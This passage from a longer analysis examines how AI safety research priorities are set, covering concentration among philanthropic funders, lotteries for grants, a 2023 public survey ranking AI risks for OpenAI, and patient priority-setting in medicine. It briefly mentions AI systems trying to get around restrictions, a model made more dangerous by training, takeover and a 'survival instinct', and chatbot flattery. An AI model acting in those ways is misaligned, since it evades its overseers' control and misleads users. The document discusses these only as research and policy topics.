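These figures are rough. Many are guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another. Two small funders have no estimate for 2026. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the foundation's own because the two cover slightly different grants. The bulletin also leaves out government funding and AI companies' spending on their own research, so it measures only how concentrated philanthropic funding is.

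AI safety philanthropy has around ten funders, but its money is about as concentrated as if it were split equally among two or three. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each organisation's share and adding up the results. Dividing 1 by that total gives the number of equal-sized organisations that would be just as concentrated, which for AI safety philanthropy is about 1.8 in 2025 and 2.6 in 2026.

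The funders are also less independent of one another than the table suggests. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for much of the growth in other funding, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder runs the foundation's work on AI resilience. Its funding makes the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving but more dependent on money tied to an AI company. Lightcone Commons, a new fund among the "others", will get its initial money partly from Moskovitz and partly from Jaan Tallinn, who also pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A researcher turned down by one of these funders can apply to another, but the same donor may finance both.

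### Speed, early support and variety

Funders can act quickly, which is an argument for letting them set priorities. Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant in 12 days, whereas a citizens' assembly typically takes most of a year. An assembly that tried to respond to the July incidents would have finished long after the companies had changed their tests.

But this argument applies mainly to individual grants. The split between spending on fraud and spending on loss of control does not usually have to change in 12 days. A foundation could consult the public about that split once a year and still let its staff approve grants as quickly as they do now. Emergencies are an exception, and a funder could keep some money in reserve for them.

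Funders can also support work on a risk before most people take it seriously. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* dates Open Philanthropy's first grants to 2015, when the field was new. Open Philanthropy later supported Redwood Research, a non-profit that pioneered methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they try to get around their restrictions. AISI now works on the same problem. Kitcher's worry about a tyranny of the ignorant applies here, because a majority vote in 2015 would probably not have paid for any of this work.

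It is harder to know how much credit funders deserve in general for supporting work on neglected risks. People remember when a funder backed work on a neglected risk that later turned out to matter, but they have no list of the risks that every funder ignored. Funders who are free to support unpopular work are also free to leave a topic out for years without explaining why. If a small group of donors cares little about algorithmic bias, for example, their independence from public opinion makes the gap more likely to last.

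Having several funders should help offset any one funder's blind spots, as Open Philanthropy itself has argued. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it described itself and its main donor as a "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for the field, and hoped that others would correct for what it missed. As an example, it said it had been slow to act on the view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had paid for some of this work in the meantime.

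Open Philanthropy also noted that its main donor does not want to support some promising groups, such as certain conservative organisations working on AI policy. Many organisations would rather get only a minority of their money from any one source. These are strong reasons for having more funders, but Open Philanthropy was also recruiting donors and offering to advise them. If new donors follow the recommendations of the foundation that already dominates the field, funding will grow without much more variety of judgement.

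Having a variety of funders also does not guarantee fairness to the people affected. Ten wealthy donors could disagree about interpretability and all ignore workers who might lose their jobs. Competition between funders makes it more likely that someone will support an unusual idea, but only if a funder finds it interesting.

### Whether commercial research is a problem for Kitcher

Kitcher's ideal deliberators divide a single budget for everyone they represent, but AI safety has no such budget, and companies own much of what researchers would need to study. In *Commercialization and the limits of well ordered science*, Fernández Pinto argues that Kitcher's ideal is a limited guide to commercialised science because it takes too little account of how the organisation of science has changed in recent decades.

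Fernández Pinto (2020) explains in *Open Science for private Interests?* that intellectual property rights let companies control the research they pay for. Some have used this control to hide results that the public needed to know or to restrict other people's research. Her examples of industries that have obstructed knowledge include tobacco and pharmaceuticals.

Anthropic behaved much better than that after the July incidents. It published an experiment in which its own training tasks made a model more dangerous, an unflattering result for the company. But outsiders could not easily have run the experiment because they did not have the tasks, and Anthropic decided what to publish and when. A public panel deciding whether to fund research on this problem would have had to rely largely on the company's account.

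Kitcher could reply that none of this counts against his ideal. If companies hide results or ignore risks that ideal deliberators would want researchers to study, then the ideal shows what is wrong with the way society pays for research. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks commercial science refutes the ideal, because people's failure to meet a standard does not show that the standard is wrong.

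This is less satisfactory as a reply to Fernández Pinto, who asks whether Kitcher's ideal can guide anyone. A government that used Kitcher's procedure to set its AI safety budget would need to know what companies were already studying, and whether they would stop if public money became available for the same work. Kitcher's deliberators can rely on ideal experts, so they never have to ask a company for information it would rather keep private.

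The argument is therefore mostly an objection to the funding, but the ideal of well-ordered research is also incomplete as a practical guide, because dividing public money well would not be enough to make AI safety research well-ordered. Outsiders would also need access to companies' systems and results, which is a matter for regulation as much as for research budgets.

### Choosing by lottery

Kitcher's procedure and the funders' procedures both assume that somebody can tell in advance which research is likely to succeed. Shaw (2018), in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, questions this assumption and develops an alternative from the work of Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher best known for denying that science has a single method. Feyerabend was a pluralist who thought that scientists should develop many competing theories, including ones that most of their colleagues reject.

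Unlimited pluralism would be expensive, so Shaw modifies it with ideas from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce about the economics of choosing which theories to pursue. Shaw argues that well-ordered science depends on predicting the content and consequences of future research, and that Feyerabend gives reasons to doubt how far anyone can do this. He ends by outlining a model that allocates funding by lottery, and considers how far it is compatible with his own position. In his dissertation, *A Pluralism Worth Having*, he also describes Feyerabend's pluralism as a more promising basis for distributing funds than well-ordered science, and examines what it implies for using peer review to predict which proposals will succeed.

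Specialists disagree about tractability, which gives some support to this scepticism. If experts cannot agree whether a line of research will make progress, their choice between two good proposals may depend mostly on who happened to review them. A lottery would at least make this randomness explicit. It would also give unfashionable ideas a chance, and no donor or company could influence the draw.

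How much a lottery would change depends on when it takes place. If AISI had drawn 60 winners at random from its 101 shortlisted proposals, each would have had a 59% chance, and reviewers' preferences would have mattered less at the final stage. A lottery among all 800 or so applications would have given each a chance of about 7.5%, but would have funded some weak projects. In both cases, applicants would still have been responding to AISI's agenda, and the winners would have worked on the risk it had chosen in advance.

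Even a lottery open to research on any AI risk would not divide money according to how much each risk matters. If projects cost about the same, a risk that attracted 60% of the applications would receive, on average, 60% of the money. Researchers tend to propose the kind of work they were trained to do, which depends partly on what funders supported in the past. Applicants could also improve their chances by submitting more applications, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals set no limit on how many ideas one person could send.

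A lottery would also face problems specific to AI safety research. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was a bet on a particular team, and few people would want to award a grant of that size by drawing lots. Some safety research involves deliberately making a model misbehave, as Anthropic's experiment did, so somebody would have to check that proposals were safe before they entered the draw.

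A lottery is therefore more useful for choosing among similar projects than among risks. A funder could first decide how much to spend on each risk, have specialists remove unsound or dangerous proposals, and then draw the winners at random. This would reduce the influence of reviewers' tastes, but the funder would still decide how much money each risk receives.

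## A public ranking of AI risks: the 2023 survey for OpenAI

AI companies usually choose their safety research without consulting the public, but in 2023 OpenAI agreed to hear which risks a sample of Americans wanted companies to test for. The Collective Intelligence Project, which experiments with public participation in technology decisions, surveyed 1,000 people over two weeks in June and then arranged for six of them to meet with OpenAI. It published the results that October as *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*.

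### Why the organisers asked about evaluations

The organisers wanted to influence a specific decision about which evaluations researchers should develop. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it affects people. Saffron Huang, one of the organisation's two founders, said in OpenAI's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), a recorded discussion, that evaluations need not be technical. For example, a psychologist might run a randomised trial of how chatbots affect mental health. She said that hardly any such evaluations existed, and hoped that a ranked list with both expert and public input, in effect a small research agenda, would help direct resources to the most important ones.

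Divya Siddarth, the other founder, said that evaluations also don't require people to agree. If one person worries about manipulation and another about bias, researchers can test for both, whereas a single chatbot has to behave one way or the other.

But this second reason fits awkwardly with the method the organisers used, a wiki survey, in which people repeatedly choose between two statements. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) argues that comparing pairs may not be useful when options can carry equal weight and choosing one does not mean giving up another. Siddarth liked evaluations because they have this property. The method still makes sense if researchers lack the time and money to build every test at once, because somebody then has to decide which to build first. But it does not show how large a share each risk should get, so a funder who learns that people put misuse above bias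 does not learn whether to spend slightly more on misuse or ten times as much.

### The sample and the statements

The 1,000 participants matched national census figures for age, gender, income and region. The organisers did not report the participants' education or politics. They told people during recruitment that the results would inform decisions at leading AI companies, which may have attracted people who already cared about the subject.

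Siddarth thought it would be no use asking members of the public to design evaluations, so the survey asked about their concerns. Each statement in it described something people might want to ensure to make AI safe for the public. The organisers wrote the first 92 statements, and participants added another 44, not counting the duplicates and unsuitable entries that the organisers removed.

The organisers' own statements fell into three categories. Some described a risk or harm, others concerned who uses AI or is harmed by it and how those groups differ, and the rest dealt with measuring and reducing risks, including who should do it, how often, and whether the public should see the results. The survey therefore mixed statements about which risks matter with statements about what to do about them, and this affected the results more than any other feature of the design.

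### How votes become a score

The organisers ran the survey on All Our Ideas, the website that Salganik and Levy created for wiki surveys. The website gives each statement a score from 0 to 100, using a formula that Salganik and Levy set out in a supplement to their paper. It adds one to the number of times the statement has won, divides by its total number of votes plus two, and multiplies by 100, so a statement with no votes starts at 50.

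Suppose a survey opens with a statement about fraud, which wins 60 of its first 90 comparisons. Late in the survey, somebody adds a statement about jobs, which wins three of its first four.

| Statement | Wins | Losses | Score | After one more win | After one more loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not help criminals commit fraud | 60 | 30 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| AI does not put people out of work | 3 | 1 | 66.7 | 71.4 | 57.1 |

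The statement about jobs is narrowly ahead, but one more vote could raise its score by five points or lower it by ten. Under the website's statistical assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the fraud statement's true win rate is between about 56% and 76%. For the jobs statement, that range is 28% to 95%, so nobody could say with confidence which statement people prefer.

The website partly corrects for this by showing pairs with few votes more often, which helps late statements catch up. But it cannot collect votes on a new statement from people who have already finished. The rank of a statement added on the last day would also depend on the opinions of whoever happened to take part that day.

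The scoring rule has two other weaknesses. Someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once, so the votes can be unrepresentative even when the sample matches the census. The rule also counts a win over an unpopular statement as much as a win over a popular one. Salganik and Levy developed a slower statistical method that avoids both problems, and its scores correlated at about 0.95 with the website's in the two surveys they studied. This supports the broad pattern of the results but gives less assurance about small differences in score.

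The report on the 2023 survey gives scores without vote counts or margins of error. New York's survey on a greener city, where each idea appeared in about 240 comparisons on average, suggests roughly how large the margins might be. With that many votes, a score of 67 would have a margin of about six points either way, even if every vote were independent. The top five statements in the 2023 survey scored between 63 and 67, so their exact order probably means little. The gap between the highest score, 67, and the lowest, 20, is far too large to be due to chance.

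The most popular statement's score of 67 also means that it lost about one comparison in three, so ranking first does not show a strong consensus.

### What came first

The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average score. They also separated categories that describe a risk from those that describe a way of dealing with risks.

| Rank | Category | Statements | Kind |
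|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 | Response |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 | Response |
| 3 | Governance | 32 | Response |
| 4 | Misuse | 19 | Risk |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 | Risk |
| 6 | Advanced AI | 10 | Risk |
| 7 | Structure of the AI industry | 6 | Risk |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 14 | Risk |
| 9 | Social and economic effects | 21 | Risk |
| 10 | Legality | 5 | Risk |
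| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | 18 | Risk |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | 3 | Risk |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 | Risk |
| 14 | Access and who is affected | 9 | Risk |
| 15 | Non-interference | 3 | Response |

The counts add up to 166, but the survey had only 136 statements, so the organisers presumably put some in more than one category.

Misuse came first among the specific risks. Because this category covers scams, hacking, surveillance, disinformation and weapons, the survey cannot help a funder choose between fraud and biological weapons, which earlier examples treated as competing priorities. Advanced AI, which includes systems that take over or develop a survival instinct, came third, ahead of bias and economic harm. This should surprise people who expect an uninformed public to dismiss such risks as science fiction. However, the category had only ten statements, and ChatGPT was then about seven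 months old and constantly in the news.

The organisers concluded that people are "more concerned about good governance than specific risks". They point out that governance ranked third despite being by far the largest category. This is a fair point, because one or two popular statements cannot raise the average of 32 statements by much.

However, people who voted for governance were not necessarily less worried about particular risks. A voter who has to choose between sufficient regulation and preventing the spread of misinformation might choose regulation because she expects it to deal with both misinformation and fraud. Her vote would then not show how much she cares about misinformation. Broad aims have a similar advantage. One of the top five statements was only that AI should help people and not hurt them, which hardly anyone opposes.

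Salganik and Levy found something similar in a survey on education for the OECD, whose staff remarked that the top priorities read like "constitutional language". But wiki surveys do not always favour general ideas. The winning idea in New York was to ban fracking in the area that supplies the city's drinking water, which was more specific than anything the Mayor's Office would have written. The difference may be that New York asked for ideas for action, while the 2023 survey put aims, risks and remedies into one contest. Separate contests for harms and remedies would have been more useful to a research funder.

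The organisers' other main conclusion was that people want regulation and reject a "Wild West". The statement with the second-highest score, 66, called for sufficient regulation, and the one with the lowest, 20, called for getting rid of regulations and letting AI run wild. But the third-lowest score, 35, went to the statement that AI models are dangerous and that governments should regulate them like nuclear weapons. So participants did not want as much regulation as possible, although some may have been objecting to the comparison with nuclear weapons.

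### Overreliance in first place

The top statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand what AI models are and how they work, and that "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern." Based on this, the organisers recommended that researchers create evaluations for overreliance, which is the survey's clearest research priority.

The statement makes two claims, so somebody who voted for it may have wanted companies to explain their products better without being especially afraid of relying on them. The category on cognitive impact, which covers AI's effects on critical thinking, literacy and creativity, came only 12th out of 15, but that rank is not strong evidence either, because the category had only three statements. The case for putting overreliance first therefore depends heavily on one ambiguous statement and on the meeting with OpenAI, where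 people discussed the subject at length.

The six people at the meeting were volunteers. The organisers contacted some of the first participants who had said they would like to attend, and spoke to them for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious and available. One of the six compared AI with satellite navigation, which has made people worse at remembering routes, and feared that AI would do the same to independent thought. She used ChatGPT daily and said, "I see myself falling into that same trap." Her testimony is useful for understanding how overreliance develops, but six volunteers cannot show how common the worry is.

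Participants cared much less about emotional dependence. A statement about people getting overly attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners scored 37, among the five lowest in the survey. By 2026, after suicides involving chatbots, this low ranking looked like a serious mistake. Some ChatGPT users had noticed the problem early, but a cross-section of the population in 2023 would have included few of them.

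In the discussion with OpenAI, Huang was unsure whether to consult a representative sample or the people whom AI would affect most, who are hard to identify while a technology is new. Consulting only users might mean hearing from the most enthusiastic people. When a risk falls mainly on a minority, the people who know about it are easily outvoted in a representative sample.

Another of the lowest-scoring statements seems to concern flattery, a problem later seen in GPT-4o. The organisers probably meant to ask for a model that does not just repeat what its user will agree with, but the word "not" is missing in the report's list. If participants saw that version, they were voting on a request for more flattery, and its score of 37 does not show whether they worried about flattery.

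### What the organisers contributed

Participants wrote all of the top five statements, although two thirds of the statements came from the organisers. If authorship had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 0.3%. Participants also wrote eight of the ten most popular ideas in the New York survey and seven of the ten in the OECD survey. Salganik and Levy explain that respondents in those surveys contributed many more ideas than the organisers did, and that the scores of respondents' ideas varied more, so some ranked at the very top and others at the very bottom. On average, respondents' ideas scored slightly lower than the organisers'.

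Only the second half of this explanation fits the 2023 survey, because participants contributed a minority of the statements. Scores for participants' statements may have varied more because participants wrote with more feeling, or because statements added late received fewer votes, which made their scores noisier. The two statements at the bottom of the table also read as though participants wrote them.

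Citizens Foundation, which runs All Our Ideas, claims in *AI Risk Prioritization* that the public "did not simply validate an expert agenda; it expanded it". The public did add statements, but it less clearly added new subjects. Apart from the one on overreliance, the top five statements asked for regulation, fact-checking and controls on harmful content, AI that helps people, and transparency about who develops it, all of which fit under the three headings the organisers started with. Salganik and Levy distinguish new information from new ways of expressing a familiar idea, and most of the winning statements seem to be new ways of expressing familiar ideas. Such statements have some value because they show officials which words people respond to, but they would not add a neglected risk to a research agenda.

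The organisers also screened participants' statements using rules they had set in advance. They excluded duplicates, nonsense, abuse, irrelevant remarks, and statements that nobody could act on. Their example of the last was a participant's view that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL".

The organisers were inconsistent in excluding a statement against building AI. There is a good argument for leaving it out, since the purpose was to choose evaluations and no evaluation would satisfy someone who wants people to stop building AI. But the organisers kept dozens of statements about governance and made them a main finding, while acknowledging that the top concerns went beyond evaluations. The excluded statement was at least as actionable as many of those that remained, because a government could halt some AI development as well as regulate it. Participants could ask only for safer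 AI, not less of it, so nobody knows how a statement against building AI would have scored.

Category averages also depend on which statements the organisers include. If a category has three statements that score 50 and the organisers add a clumsily worded one that scores 30, its average drops to 45 without anyone changing their mind. This matters most for small categories such as wellbeing, which had four statements.

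Turning the ranking into recommendations required more judgement. Huang admitted that people might not trust this interpretation, and said the organisers would publish nearly everything so others could check it. Most of their six recommendations were for companies, which they said should monitor the effects of their models after release, show that they enforce their acceptable-use rules, share data on how people use AI, explain AI better, and create ways for the public to contribute. Only the recommendation on overreliance was about which risk researchers should study.

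### Votes without a briefing

Participants voted without discussing the risks or hearing any evidence on how likely or serious they were. Unlike respondents to most opinion polls, they read what other people had written, but the result is still closer to what Kitcher calls vulgar democracy than to tutored preferences.

The meeting with OpenAI suggested that a briefing might have mattered. One participant found out there that chatbots do not generally learn directly from their conversations with people. He had apparently believed that he could teach a chatbot to behave differently, and wished somebody had made this public "so I didn't have to learn it just now". He was among the keenest of the 1,000 participants, and the others probably knew no more.

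How much a lack of technical knowledge matters depends on what people are judging. Someone can dislike the idea of losing the ability to think independently without knowing how a language model works. But to decide whether overreliance deserves more research than a takeover by advanced AI, they need some idea of how likely a takeover is. The survey asked people to make both kinds of judgement with a single click.

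The category on understanding AI came second, so participants seem to have recognised the gap themselves. An organiser could reasonably treat this as a request for a briefing before the next survey.

### What OpenAI did with the results

OpenAI joined the project as a "committed audience", meaning it would attend the meeting, consider the report and respond to it. It did not promise to follow the ranking. *Alignment Assemblies*, a page describing the Collective Intelligence Project's experiments, goes further, saying that the results "will be used to inform model evaluations and release criteria".

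The report prints OpenAI's two-paragraph response in full. OpenAI agreed on the need for "more thorough evaluation and clearer articulation of the overreliance issue", but noted that it had already discussed overreliance in the document it published about GPT-4's risks. It listed several existing activities, including a network of outside testers and grants to ten teams experimenting with public input. It said it was committed to research in line with the recommendations, but did not promise a particular evaluation, budget or date. OpenAI also mentioned sending the survey to some ChatGPT users, but the report does not explain whether or how the organisers used their answers.

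No later evaluation of overreliance is documented as having come from the survey. The closest connection is through Lama Ahmad, who worked with the organisers at OpenAI. She co-wrote *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which calls for much the same research as the 2023 report but does not mention the survey. OpenAI had identified the risk before the survey, so her involvement does not show that the public's ranking had any effect.

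Ibrahim and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies that Ahmad co-wrote, one on emotional use of ChatGPT and one on the psychosocial effects of using chatbots. The second was a randomised trial much like the one Huang had imagined. But participants had ranked emotional attachment among their lowest concerns, so researchers following the ranking would have had little reason to start with it.

Progress has been slow partly because overreliance is hard to measure. In older experiments, a person answers a question, sees a computer's advice and then answers again. Researchers count how often people switch to the computer's answer, or measure how far they move towards it. Someone who estimates a distance as 100 miles, sees the computer's figure of 200 and changes the estimate to 150 has moved halfway. The change counts as overreliance if the advice was wrong.

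Ibrahim and colleagues explain why such experiments work badly for chatbots. People exchange many messages with a chatbot, accept some parts of an answer and reject others, and may not notice how it has affected their thinking. Advice about a career or a relationship often can't be checked against a correct answer. The researchers suggest planting errors to see whether people check a chatbot's answers, comparing a user's draft with the final text, and asking people weeks later whether the advice helped.

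They concede there is little evidence that overreliance on chatbots is a pressing problem in practice, but attribute this partly to the lack of valid ways to measure it. The public's ranking was useful here because specialists who only fund research on well-documented harms would be slow to fund work on one that nobody can yet measure, while people who notice overreliance in their own lives can ask for it to be measured.

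### Other surveys of the public and experts

A single survey from 2023 could easily be misleading, but later surveys can be used to check some of its results. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compares the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts, all surveyed between August and October 2024. The table shows how many in each group were extremely or very concerned about four risks.

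| Concern | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |

Some of these results support the 2023 ranking. Most people worry about inaccurate information, and performance and truthfulness ranked second among the specific risks. Both of Pew's groups were more likely to worry that the American government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among the public, majorities of both Republicans (55%) and Democrats (64%) held this view. But 62% of the public had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies. People who ranked governance first in 2023 may have wanted it without expecting to get it.

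The results on jobs and human connection fit less well. Over half of the public was very worried about each in Pew Research Center's survey, but in 2023 social and economic effects ranked ninth and wellbeing 13th. Opinion may have changed in the year between the surveys. The methods also differ. Pew asked about each concern separately, so people could be very worried about all of them. In a wiki survey, people choose between two ideas, so someone very worried about unemployment would still vote against it if they thought the alternative, such as preventing violence, mattered more. The 2023 question was also about making AI "safe", which many people may not associate with jobs, and the category for social and economic effects included the environment, democracy and who profits from AI.

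The largest gap between the public and the experts concerns jobs. The public is more worried, but Pew found that experts were much more likely to think AI could already do certain work better than people, such as driving (51% of experts and 19% of the public). This suggests that the public's greater worry doesn't come from overestimating what AI can do. Experts may know of good reasons to expect new jobs to replace the old ones. They also have less to fear, since 76% of them thought AI was more likely to benefit than to harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

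This matters for AI safety research because specialists can draw up a long list of urgent work that leaves out job losses, as the Singapore meetings showed. An expert's view of whether AI will eliminate jobs deserves more weight than a lay person's, but an expert's lack of worry about job losses deserves less if it comes from having a secure career.

Experts also disagree with one another. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) suspected that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats, so they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* Organisers choosing experts to brief a panel should therefore not assume that the best-known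 ones are typical.

More recent comparisons have similar findings, though they add less new evidence than their dates suggest. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a journal article that found experts more optimistic than the public and more inclined to prioritize benefits over hazards. Stanford's 2026 AI Index also describes a gap in optimism, but its figures come from Pew's 2024 survey, as Rossi (2026) notes in *When experts and the public see AI differently*. AI has changed a great deal since then, and opinion may have too.

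The public and specialists may mean different things by "loss of control". According to a summary of Robert Wiblin's interview about Pew's research, the public's greatest fears are the erosion of humanity and loss of control, which have more to do with personal and social decline than with catastrophe. One of the six people who met OpenAI feared that governments would rely on AI for their decisions and that this would "make us lose control over our life". He thought this might happen even if the decisions were better than those people make now. Specialists who study loss of control mostly mean a system that escapes human supervision, so a funder who paid for their research in response to the public's fear would be addressing a different problem.

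## Patients and the public setting research priorities in medicine and nanotechnology

The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation founded in 2003, helps patients, their carers and health professionals choose questions for medical research together. As a standard step, it checks their concerns against existing research, which nobody did when Americans ranked AI risks for OpenAI in 2023. Each of its "priority-setting partnerships" usually deals with one condition and produces a list of ten questions. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* (Crocker, Moore and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 150 partnerships that have published their priorities.

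### From 600 questions to ten

A Canadian partnership on childhood cancer followed the alliance's method. Jibb (2024) reports the partnership's numbers in *Abstracts of the 39th Annual CAPO Conference*, and Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) explain the method's general rules in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*.

1. The organisers gathered questions through a national online survey of patients, survivors, relatives and clinicians. The 352 respondents sent in more than 600.
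2. The organisers removed questions outside the partnership's scope, combined similar ones, and checked the rest against published evidence. By the alliance's rules, a question stays on the list if no reliable systematic review (a study that collects and assesses all the research on a question) from the past three years addresses it, or if such a review finds the answer still uncertain. This left 50 questions.
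3. In a second survey, 201 people ranked the 50 questions, and the organisers took the top 24 forward.
4. Participants discussed the shortlist at a workshop. Partnerships normally divide the workshop into small groups, which rank the questions in up to three rounds. Neutral facilitators combine the groups' rankings after each round and change the membership of the groups at least once.
5. The whole workshop agreed on a top ten.

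Most of the reduction happened before the ranking began. Many of the 600 questions were probably near-duplicates, but somebody had to decide which differences in wording mattered. The organisers of the 2023 survey on AI had similar power. In a partnership, however, patients and carers sit on the steering group that oversees these decisions.

The workshop resembles Kitcher's ideal conversation in that people explain why a question matters to them, hear other people's reasons, and rank the questions again. But the method doesn't include expert estimates of how likely research is to answer each question, which Kitcher's deliberators would need before they could divide a budget. A top ten therefore shows what people want from research, but not where money would achieve most.

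### What patients want studied

The alliance grew partly out of a study of knee osteoarthritis. In 2000 Tallon and colleagues found that drug trials made up the vast majority of published research on treatments for it, although patients and clinicians had little enthusiasm for them. Both groups wanted more rigorous tests of physiotherapy and surgery, and of ways to help patients cope with the disease.

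Crowe and colleagues looked for the same mismatch in the first 14 partnerships, which covered conditions from asthma to tinnitus. They classified the 126 treatments mentioned in the partnerships' priorities and compared them with the treatments in random samples of trials recruiting in Britain over roughly the same period. The table gives their results, with the corrections they published six months later.

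| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| All others, including exercise, education, psychological therapy and diet | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Profit does not fully explain why trials favor drugs. Companies have an obvious reason to test products they can sell, but drugs also made up twice as large a share of treatments in non-commercial trials as in the partnerships' priorities.

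The comparison is rough. The criteria for including trials did not mention the 14 conditions, so part of the gap may reflect which illnesses had partnerships. For example, drugs are probably less important for pressure ulcers than for many other conditions. Studies of non-drug treatments may also use methods that a registry of clinical trials does not capture.

A study of kidney disease avoids the first of these problems because it covers a single illness. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* reports that only about 20% of clinical research addressed the top ten priorities of patients on or nearing dialysis. The figure was about the same in leading journals, trial registries and national funders' grants. Four of the ten priorities received almost no attention.

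This mismatch occurs within a single disease, whereas the 10/90 gap concerned how money was divided between diseases. Crowe and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mismatch besides profit. The first is that some questions may never occur to researchers. The asthma partnership revealed strong support for research on breathing exercises, and a randomised trial followed. The chair of a national group of respiratory researchers said that nobody would otherwise have known the subject had so much support. The second reason is that drug trials are usually simpler to design and interpret than trials of psychological therapy or of changes in how a hospital runs its services.

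The way funders invite proposals also seems to affect what gets studied. Crowe and colleagues describe an earlier study of non-commercial British trials funded between 1980 and 2002. Funders that mostly waited for researchers to propose ideas paid for a narrow range of treatments, mainly drugs, and mainly for cancer and heart disease. Government health departments, which mostly chose topics before inviting proposals, supported many more kinds of treatment for a much wider range of problems. An AI safety funder that relied on researchers' own ideas might likewise get many proposals to modify models and few to study how fraud victims recover their money.

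None of this proves that researchers are studying the wrong things. If drug research is more likely to succeed, a funder could reasonably spend more on it than patients' priorities suggest. But nobody has shown that this explains the gap, and the fact that a study is hard to design is a poor reason to leave a question unanswered for decades.

### What happens to a top ten

Publishing a top ten does not oblige anyone to pay for the research. In a dissertation summary, *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, Tatum analysed 525 questions from the alliance's lists and found that 17% had led to funded research, or fewer than two per list. The figure rises to 45% if earlier steps, such as a funder's brief inviting proposals, are also counted. Questions were more likely to lead to funded research if they ranked higher on a list or if they specified the patients, the treatment, the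 alternative to compare it with and the outcome to measure.

These figures do not show how much difference the lists made, because funders might have paid for some of the research anyway. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, give some reason to suspect that they would have. They interviewed 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships, and heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a priority or dropped a topic because it was missing from a list. Researchers tended to cite a top ten in support of a study they already wanted to do. Only three interviewees were researchers from outside a partnership who had worked with its list, so this evidence is thin, but it fits the low rate of funding.

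A recent study of British childhood cancer research compares one partnership's priorities with how research funding was spent. Children chose five questions at their own workshop for the partnership, and the organisers included all five in the final shortlist of 23. Four of them reached the top ten. The children's first choice, a better experience of being in hospital, came sixth.

Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, then matched the 23 questions to 452 studies funded since January 2020, at a total cost of nearly £113 million. None of the studies addressed five of the questions, including the children's first choice. Some of the grants predate the list, because the study period began when the partnership was still collecting questions. The study also left out grants for research centres and staff,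 and 17 of the 63 funders contacted declined to take part or did not reply. Even so, the five questions have clearly not attracted much interest.

The top-ranked question was whether researchers could find effective and kinder treatments for children with cancer. Four in five studies addressed it, and they received £94 million. The question is so broad that almost any study of cancer treatment would fit it, so the high share doesn't necessarily mean the partnership succeeded. Most of the matching studies were pre-clinical, meaning laboratory work still some way from helping patients. Some of the people Staley and colleagues interviewed worried that researchers could "game the system" by fitting a favourite project under a broad priority.

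Bish and colleagues also describe a meeting of 16 organisations that fund cancer research, held after the partnership had finished. The funders mostly thought they were already funding what they should. Bish and colleagues wonder whether each assumed that someone else was covering the rest or thought other work was more important. AI safety funders could also assume that someone else is funding work on bias or job losses. A shared record of grants, sorted by risk, would at least show them whether that was true.

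A priority's meaning can also change as funders and researchers turn it into a study. One partnership leader told Staley and colleagues that a funder had consulted nobody from the partnership and issued a call so badly worded that no researcher could write a proposal for it. In another case, the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a public funder, asked for a survey of how the health service manages continence problems in disabled children. Parents working with one research team pointed out that the survey would miss how families managed these problems themselves. The team added this to its application, which succeeded, and two of the parents became co-investigators.

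Staley and colleagues found that a priority seemed more likely to become a study when the organisations in the partnership were committed to acting on the results. Some charities have run a partnership and then paid for research on its priorities themselves. The Lyme disease partnership, by contrast, could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group, and seven years later no British research had addressed its priorities. The NIHR has since made funding more routine with a standing call for research on partnerships' questions, advertised in Health and Care Research Wales' *2025/331 NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships rolling funding opportunity*.

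### Choosing among six uses of nanotechnology

In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, consulted people about nanotechnology, which involves making materials and devices on a scale of billionths of a metre. Few of them would have known much about the subject, whereas patients already know the illness they are discussing. The council had decided to spend £15 million on nanotechnology's uses in medicine. The physicist Richard Jones, who advised the council, wrote that year that the technology's likely effects on society were still speculative.

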